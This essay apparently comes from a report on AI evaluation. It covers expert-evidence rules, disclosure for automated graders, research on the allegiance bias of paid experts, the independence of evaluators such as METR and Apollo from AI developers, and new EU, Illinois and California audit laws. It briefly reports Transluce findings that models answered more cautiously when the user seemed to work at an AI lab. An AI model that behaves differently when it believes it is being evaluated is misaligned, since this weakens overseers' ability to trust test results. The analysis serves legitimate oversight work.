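The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new text, set out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers only "artificial intelligence" and repeats the four conditions in full. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could rely on other proof only "in exceptional circumstances." The narrower scope addresses the complaint that the earlier draft was too broad, but it would probably exclude the AirTag case, which the committee's reporter had called exactly the kind of case that can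 happen without such a rule.

The committee held back the new draft from public comment so that it could first consult technology experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether a rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and Rule 707 remains a draft at the end of 2026.

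### Explaining a grader or testing it

The drafters also had to decide what to do about systems that nobody can explain. The law professors Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article the committee's papers quote, want judges to admit AI evidence only if an expert can trace how the system reached its conclusion. They point to a program that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag found only in the horse pictures. Another program distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Both gave correct answers on the pictures they had, but they relied on cues that would be unreliable on other pictures.

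Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent tests instead. They borrow a question from AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights. Feigenson and Carney say they know of no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

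According to the note to the revised rule, a judge should usually find that a party has not shown a process to be reliable if nobody can explain it, but validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome this.

Testing is a better standard for automated graders than written explanations, because a grader's explanation of a verdict is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the verdict. But the horse program would have passed any test that used pictures from the same collection. A test is convincing only if its answers resemble the ones the grader will mark and include some without the easy clues, such as well-written answers that are dangerous and clumsy ones that are correct.

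### What users of automated grades should disclose

The revised note lists things for judges to consider, including whether testing took place in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access. Together with the cases, the list suggests what anyone who publishes or relies on automated grades should report:

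- The exact version of the model and the date of use. A provider may change the model behind a familiar name, and the old validation then no longer applies. The organiser can rerun the labelled answers after each change.
- The full prompt, the criteria and their weights, with reasons for the weights. The expert in *Weber* could not supply the first of these, and the expert in *Jackson* could not supply the last. It also helps to run part of the test twice and report how many verdicts change.
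- The validation sample, including who labelled it, how they settled disagreements, how the organiser chose the answers, and whether engineers had used any of them to adjust the grader.
- Misses and false alarms for each important type of item, with their margins of error, and separate figures for answers from the grader's own model.
- The name of a person who answers for the result.

Error rates are the item publishers are most likely to compress into one number. Suppose a grader misses 2 of 60 planted dosage errors and 9 of 40 planted drug interactions. Its overall miss rate is 11%, and a hospital that read only that figure would not know that the grader missed nearly a quarter of the interactions.

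Publishing everything allows developers to train a model specifically to score well under the grader's instructions. Forum AI publishes its standards and validation method but keeps its test questions private. It aims to reuse about 65% of the questions from one round to the next, so that it can compare results over time, and replaces the rest. An organiser could show the prompt and questions to an outside reviewer in confidence, much as courts protect trade secrets with sealed records and protective orders. Organisers have no similar reason to withhold the error rates, since nobody can use them to cheat.

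A named person should be responsible for an AI grader's scores, because nobody can cross-examine a program, remove it from a professional register, or make it bear the consequences of its errors. That person should have read a sample of the grader's verdicts, be able to defend the choice of criteria, and have the authority to withdraw the scores.

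## Independence from the party that pays

The person responsible for an AI grader's scores often works for the developer of the model being scored. Independence means having no financial, managerial or operational dependence on the party being evaluated. An evaluator who lacks it may still be right, but readers who cannot check the work themselves have good reason to ask who paid for it.

An evaluator's judgement faces three separate threats, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others:

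- Selection: the client looks for an expert who already holds a convenient opinion. The expert may be perfectly sincere.
- Drift: the expert starts with an open mind but leans towards whoever did the hiring.
- Context: information with no bearing on the question sways the judgement, such as a detective's remark that the suspect has confessed.

A party's choice of expert can mislead a court even if every expert is honest. Suppose one qualified expert in ten believes that a drug is safe. A company that privately consults ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one who does, and the jury will hear only from that one. Experts can also drift toward the side that pays them, deliberately or not. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good member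 of the team.

### An experiment on allegiance

In real cases, psychologists for the prosecution and the defence have often given the same sex offender different scores on the same test, with each score favouring the psychologist's own side. Lawyers had chosen all the experts, so those cases could not separate the effect of lawyers picking experts who already leaned their way from the effect of experts shifting toward the side that hired them.

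In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led each to believe that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All the experts scored the same four files from real past cases. According to Big Think, they used Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, a test that predicts whether a sex offender will reoffend. The checklist requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and earlier convictions.

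Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. In the largest effect, the two groups' averages differed by 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the client made no difference. The effects were larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to the scorer's judgement.

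Random assignment makes this good evidence of drift, but 0.85 was the largest effect, and the researchers claim an allegiance effect only among some experts. The effect could be larger or smaller in real cases, where an expert who works with a lawyer for months has more time to become loyal but also expects cross-examination.

The participants did not recognise the problem in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* recounts that the researchers later sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, the participants typically named people who worked in a different setting from their own. An evaluator's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is impartial.

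Allegiance may also depend on the quality of the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises later research suggesting that defence experts judge flawed evidence more harshly than prosecution experts do. Much of the evidence about AI risk is incomplete and ambiguous, so an evaluator who wants to favour a developer can often do so without saying anything false.

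### Information that the expert did not need

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, tested five experienced fingerprint examiners without their knowledge. A colleague gave each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in casework about five years earlier. The colleague said that the pair came from a notorious FBI mistake, in which the bureau had linked an innocent American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners were told to ignore that story and judge the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original verdict.

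The study was tiny and had no comparison group, and examiners sometimes change their minds without prompting. In Ulery and colleagues' retest, examiners changed about 11% of their matches. But if ordinary inconsistency at that rate were the only cause, the chance of at least four of the five examiners changing their verdicts would be less than 1 in 1,000.

DNA analysis is more objective, but mixtures of several people's DNA still call for judgement. Dror and Hampikian tested this in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), using a mixture from a gang rape in Georgia. One of the attackers had named Kerry Robinson as part of a plea deal, and the state's two analysts, who knew about the case, concluded that Robinson might have contributed to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case.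 Twelve excluded Robinson, four called the data inconclusive and one agreed with the state's analysts. A judge threw out Robinson's conviction in 2020.

The two laboratories may have had different rules for interpreting mixtures, so context may not explain the whole gap. But the 17 analysts also disagreed with one another, which means the data were ambiguous enough that outside information could influence an analyst's conclusion.

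A pathologist who examines a dead child needs the child's medical history but not the police's opinion of the mother. Laboratories can have a case manager hold back what the examiner doesn't need, and examiners can record an initial conclusion before they see the rest of the case information. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's risk report has a similar problem, because the report contains both the evidence and the developer's conclusion. The evaluator could ask for the data first and write down what it seems to show before reading the developer's interpretation.

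### What courts do about paid experts

American courts mostly let the jury judge an expert's bias, after the opposing lawyer has asked how much the expert charges and how often he testifies for the same side. But jurors usually hear that both sides' experts are well paid, so they can't tell from that which expert is more biased.

Canadian judges, by contrast, can exclude a partisan expert. The rule comes from *White Burgess Langille Inman v Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), in which shareholders sued their company's former auditors for negligence after another accounting firm, Grant Thornton, found problems in the accounts. The shareholders' expert was a partner in a different office of Grant Thornton. The auditors objected that she could hardly contradict her own firm, which might be sued if its earlier work proved wrong. The Supreme Court of Canada made impartiality both a duty experts owe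 the court and a condition for admitting their evidence. A judge can ask whether the expert would have given the same opinion if hired by the other side.

The Court nevertheless let the accountant's evidence in. An expert who recognises the duty and promises to fulfil it normally passes the test, unless the other side shows a realistic reason for concern. Working for one of the parties does not by itself disqualify an expert, though a direct financial interest in the outcome is more serious. The Court expected exclusions to be rare. Murrie's participants could probably all have made that promise sincerely, so the Canadian test can catch open partisans but misses most experts whose opinions drift towards the side that hired them.

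Courts and professional bodies have also restricted how lawyers pay experts. Most American states forbid fees that depend on the outcome of the case, as does English guidance for experts. These rules remove the most obvious incentive to favor the client, but an expert on a flat fee may still want to be hired again.

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed in *Blind Expertise* (2010) that expert witnesses write their opinions without knowing which side requested them. A lawyer would go to an intermediary, which would choose a qualified expert and pass on the file without naming the client. The lawyer could then use the opinion or discard it. A jury that heard the opinion would also learn that the expert had not known who the client was.

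Blinding prevents drift up to the day the expert signs the report, and it prevents selection if the intermediary chooses the expert at random. It doesn't stop a lawyer from requesting ten blind opinions and using the one that helps, so the other side has to be able to find out how many the lawyer requested. Robertson and David Yokum later found that mock jurors considered blind experts more credible, which gives a lawyer with a good case a reason to use one voluntarily.

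### How AI developers can influence their evaluators

A developer that commissions an evaluation chooses the evaluator and influences what becomes public. It usually also grants the access and sets the deadline, and it can choose the question. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose company sells such assessments, warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The digital rights group CDT similarly argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

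METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour, take opposite approaches to payment. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from the staff of leading developers. It does accept a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Apollo asks for a fair market fee, following the practice of established industries, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

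Apollo's rules resemble the courts' ban on contingent fees and, like that ban, leave an incentive to win repeat business. METR has no fee to lose, but it needs access to unreleased models, which only their developers can give.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on a pilot assessment with four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any careful evaluator would drop weak claims, so these omissions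 suggest bias only if METR would have kept equally weak claims that flattered a company.

The pilot also let any company withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its private information. Suppose ten developers commission assessments and the three that get bad results withdraw. The public then sees only the seven good reports. Developers can select results in this way, rather than selecting experts, even if the evaluator never softens a finding.

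In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and too little detail in its questions to reveal much about risk. The review is evidence that METR does not simply repeat what developers want to hear, but it cannot show whether an evaluator with no relationship to protect would have been harsher. An experiment like Murrie's could measure the difference. Researchers would give experienced evaluators the same file of evidence about an unnamed model, tell some that their client was the developer and others that it was a regulator, and compare their conclusions.

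### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

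Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely and state whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

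Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how one company has sped up its research would help its rivals, and a faster race could make AI more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would redact the same details and could give the same reason, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

The redactions matter because the estimate is so uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement where experts might disagree. The experts in *Joiner* offered little more than their word for the link between the studies and their opinion. METR gives its readers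 more than that, but they still have to take its word for much of the evidence.

METR's conclusions were only partly favourable to the company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. That promise protects conclusions better than evidence, since almost any detailed evidence about an AI company's research is commercially sensitive. A second evaluator could read the redacted material in confidence and publish only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

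### Can the most capable evaluators be independent?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

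Expertise and independence conflict in practice. People learn how leading models work mostly by building them, so many of the best-qualified evaluators used to work for a developer or hope to. Evaluators without that background still need a developer's cooperation to see anything that isn't public.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for close access. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time, so it could already have done damage inside the company. The risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test these by sending questions to the finished product. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit if developers accepted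 its argument, but the argument is sound.

Critics of embedding accept that evaluators need access. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people more than to documents, and thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. But he warns that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

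Access as an employee can change an evaluator's results. Krywko also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. An embedded evaluator should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

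In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a company. Gyges estimates that the free tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

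The points about size and revocable access are hard to rebut. Gyges also suggests that some of METR's funding came indirectly from investors in Anthropic, through a grant-maker and a research institute, but admits to having no proof that anyone intended this. Accounting rules may be a poor guide for a field this small, because excluding everyone with friends at a leading developer might leave evaluators who are independent but cannot recognise a misleading test result.

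In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, because its members share funders and people have moved between them and the industry. The chief executive of one member used to be a policy adviser at OpenAI. Such moves are the usual way to gain relevant experience, so they do not prove bias in any particular case. But if most evaluators have the same background and funders, they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, and a second opinion from another member of the group would be less independent than it looks.

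Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would rely less on the evaluator's character. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can form their own views. Outsiders could then see which evaluators are competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra's position is the most practical of these. Its limit, which Cotra accepts and the redacted assessment shows, is that redactions will keep some evidence from the public.

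Developers could reduce the conflict of interest by dividing the work. People with inside knowledge and close access would collect the evidence, and people with no ties to the developer would decide what it means. The second group would need enough expertise to notice missing evidence and the right to make the first group collect more.

### Which remedy meets which threat

| Remedy | Selection | Drift | Context |
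|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Partly | Little | No |
| Cooling-off periods | No | Partly | No |
| Pooled funding | Only if developers do not choose | Partly | No |
| Assignment by a third party | Yes | Partly | No |
| Blinding graders to the model | No | Yes, for grading | Partly |
| Right to publish | Partly | Partly | No |

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, and readers can't discount a conflict they don't know about. But disclosure can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated the value, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

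Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its evaluator. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Barring evaluators from taking a job with the developer for a year after an evaluation would address the job offers. A long ban on former employees working as evaluators would have a bigger drawback, because their knowledge of current models quickly goes out of date.

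Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. But if each developer chooses its own evaluator, the evaluator still has a reason to please that developer. Pooling therefore works best when a third party assigns the evaluators, as one proposed clearinghouse would.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to falsely report a reading as within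 the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment is the best reason to expect that having a third party assign evaluators would help, but it can't show how much each measure contributed. It is also much easier for a second technician to repeat a smoke reading than for a second evaluator to repeat an 11-week investigation. Because there are so few qualified AI evaluators, the third party would have to choose among those whose field matches the question, not from everyone on a list.

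Blinding is the closest AI evaluation can come to Robertson's proposal. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer cannot favour the client's model, if the organiser mixes in answers from other models. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the organiser can ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. With two equally common models, more than about 114 correct guesses out of 200 would suggest that the blinding failed. Embedded evaluators cannot be blinded, because they have to know where they are working.

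The right to publish stops a developer from hiding a bad result, and it has grown stronger. METR said in an early statement that its work on GPT-4 and Claude was under non-disclosure agreements and that nobody should consider it an audit. Developers still control access, however. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Evaluators who fear losing access may also hesitate to publish bad results. A contract could reduce that fear by guaranteeing access for a fixed period whatever the evaluator reports, and by letting the evaluator announce that an assessment had begun even if the developer later withdrew.

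## Laws, codes and proposals that say who may evaluate or audit AI

Until recently, an AI developer that wanted an outside evaluation could hire anyone. Laws and codes from 2025 and 2026 have begun to limit that choice. Most require competence and independence in general terms, but hardly any require evidence of how often an evaluator is right.

### Screening for each case or approving in advance

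A judge applying Rule 702 screens a witness for one case and knows which question the witness will answer. The alternative is for a specialist body to approve people for a kind of work before anyone knows which cases they will handle.

The Netherlands began approving experts in advance for criminal cases in 2010, after several miscarriages of justice. The Netherlands Register of Court Experts first defines each field, such as handwriting comparison or DNA analysis, and states what lies outside it. Applicants submit a CV and reports from their past cases. A small panel that includes a lawyer and specialists in the field reads these and normally interviews the applicant, and then the register's board decides. Full registration lasts up to five years, after which experts must reapply to stay on the register. Newcomers can get a shorter, conditional registration. The board can strike off experts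 who no longer meet the requirements. Dutch judges may still appoint someone who isn't registered, but they have to give reasons.

A panel that reads an expert's reports learns far more than a judge who hears a CV. Forensic pathologists on such a panel would probably have noticed that Charles Smith had no training in their field. The assessment also adds little time per case. If it takes 30 hours and the expert writes 100 reports before renewal, it adds 18 minutes to each. But old reports mainly show whether an expert reasons carefully and writes clearly. The panel seldom knows the correct answer in those cases, such as who forged a signature, so it can't calculate an error rate unless it also tests the expert on cases with known answers.

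Approval can also go out of date, especially in AI. AI models mastered the science test GPQA in under three years, well within one Dutch registration period. An evaluator registered at the start of that period might know little about testing the models available at its end, so a register of AI evaluators would need much shorter terms, perhaps a year. A gatekeeper would still have to check that the registered expert's field fits the question.

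### The EU's code of practice

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed description of a qualified evaluator. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text.

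Appendix 3.4 applies to all the teams that test these models, including a developer's own staff. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. The code lists three indications that someone has one or the other:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published method of evaluating models for the risk, if the method has passed peer review or is in wide use;
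- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Meeting one of these is enough, and the list is only indicative. The second is closest to the actual work of evaluating, although a person can design a good test and still run one carelessly. Someone could meet the third with three years of mediocre work. Requiring two kinds of expertise together is more useful, because it prevents a developer from using only engineers to judge advice about viruses.

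The code is stronger on working conditions. It says teams should get enough computing power to repeat their tests and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. These conditions may matter as much as the qualifications, since even an excellent virologist will find little in three days with a model that refuses to answer. The glossary also suggests blinding human graders or reporting their inter-rater agreement, which is the closest the code comes to measuring evaluators' performance.

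Appendix 3.5 adds a requirement for independent external evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, be skilled and experienced in evaluating models, keep information secure and protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach their own conclusions.

A developer can skip the external evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is no riskier than an older model that has already been through the process or that predates the code. The other is when the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. In that case, the developer must account for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

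The second exemption is understandable, because a developer may be unable to find qualified evaluators. But the developer writes the call and makes the first judgement about who is qualified, so one that wants to avoid outside testing could set terms that nobody accepts. In court, a plaintiff who can't find a qualified expert usually loses, whereas a developer who can't find one may still release its model. The EU could make the exemption harder to misuse by requiring developers to publish the call, the number of applicants and the reasons for rejecting each one.

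### A score for evaluators

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and reported on the discussion in October. The participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office says its views may change, so developers do not yet have a fixed standard to meet.

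If the score adds qualifications and independence together, an evaluator could pass despite doing badly on one of them. Suppose each is worth 10 points and an evaluator needs 12 to pass. A highly qualified team that gets most of its income from the developer could pass with 10 for qualifications and 2 for independence, and so could a completely independent team that knows almost nothing about the risk. A minimum score for each would prevent both results.

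The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited people to a workshop if they had a record of high-quality evaluations or prominent work on AI governance. They are sensible people to ask, but many presumably work for organisations that the AI Office would later score, and established evaluators would benefit from criteria that favour long experience. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, or the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The rules for that panel require the Commission to recruit members through a public call and appoint them on objective criteria, which resembles the Dutch approach.

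### Illinois and the next-door neighbour

Illinois was the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. From 2028, an independent third party must check every year whether they comply.

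The bill at first did not specify who could be an auditor. At a committee hearing on 13 May 2026, the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", the newspaper publisher CNHI reported. Six days later the bill's sponsor filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which set conditions for auditors. The Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in early July.

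Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence" to perform the audit. That competence includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

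Curran's neighbour would now struggle to qualify, but the test is less strict than it sounds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring technical expertise in the safety of these models. The text of the law requires experience of hiring people who have that expertise. A well-connected consulting firm could gain that experience without understanding much of what those people told it. The clause also doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence. The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency approves the choice beforehand.

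The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failure to have a third party perform the audit. That failure might include using an auditor who wasn't competent, though a court would have to decide. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The disclosure rules may do more good. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy, with redactions where necessary to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety. If the names are not redacted, outsiders can look up these people's expertise. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid copying documents and restrict note-taking, which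 makes it harder for auditors to compare what they read with what they are told later.

The ban on financial interests doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to be rehired, which could be strong in a small market. If six developers were large enough for the law to apply and three firms shared the audits equally, each client would provide half of a firm's income from this work. A firm could comply with the ban and still be unable to afford to lose either client.

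### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, resembles a register with an entry assessment. It requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider, at a minimum, whether an organisation can assess risks and identify suitable measures and methods, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the party it assesses.

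Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so the agency can judge their planned work as well as their staff. This is better than asking only for a list of degrees, provided the agency employs people who can tell good benchmarks from bad ones.

An organisation may charge reasonable market rates but must not accept a fee that depends on its findings. Its operations and management must not depend on the party it assesses. The EU's definition also rules out financial dependence, while California requires the organisation to ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. People are bad at telling whether such relationships affect them, as the experiment with forensic psychologists showed.

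California's law is more specific than the EU code about removal. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's designation that cover false statements in applications or audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on competence. But no one is required to use a designated organisation, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework".

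CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have had the attorney general designate organisations for renewable three-year terms. The final law requires annual reports from them but sets no term, so the agency would have to add one for designations to expire. If a certified model injured someone, the early version would also have had the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in such a lawsuit but does not settle it.

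The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must give the agency certain information, display their registration number in advertisements, and sign a statement that they followed the law. They may not audit a client if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

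The digest mentions no examination or other test of competence. Registration may therefore show little more than that an auditor filled in the forms and paid the fee, but customers could easily take a state registration number as a sign of quality. The registry would still be useful as a record of complaints and removals, which customers cannot easily find now.

Legislators also weakened the rules on changing jobs. Earlier versions barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the 12 months before it. According to the final digest, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An auditor could apparently apply for one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules on reporting and independence, and the state's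 accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that its holder understands AI.

### Standards for certifiers and for a profession

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage their AI work. These include having auditors who are competent in AI and allowing enough time for the audit. A company can ask a certification body to confirm that it meets another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers matters such as responsibilities, risk assessments and records. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certification body. General rules for certifiers also forbid them to certify a management system that they recently helped a client to build.

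Other industries have long used this arrangement, and it gives someone the power to withdraw an incompetent certifier's accreditation. But the certificate covers how a company organises its work, so a developer with excellent records can hold one even if its model gives dangerous advice.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government planned to have a group of interested organisations write a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance practitioners and a description of the skills they need. These could later form the basis for professional certification or registration. The order makes sense, since an examiner can't test skills that nobody has defined. Until certification or registration is introduced, however, anyone in Britain can sell AI assurance.

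The American federal government has done less to define the role. The White House accord of September 2026 does not define who counts as an assessor. This could matter in Illinois, where a developer may follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that standard requires independent audits on terms at least roughly as strict as the state's. An agreement that does not define assessors would probably not meet that condition.

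The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Competence | Match of field | Measured proficiency | Independence | Who decides | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Past reports, usually an interview | Registration is for a defined field | Mostly judged from reports | Required | Register's board | Registration expires; board can strike off |
| EU code (external evaluators) | Expertise and evaluation experience | Must fit the risk | Not required | No financial, operational or management dependence | Developer, under AI Office supervision | No procedure |
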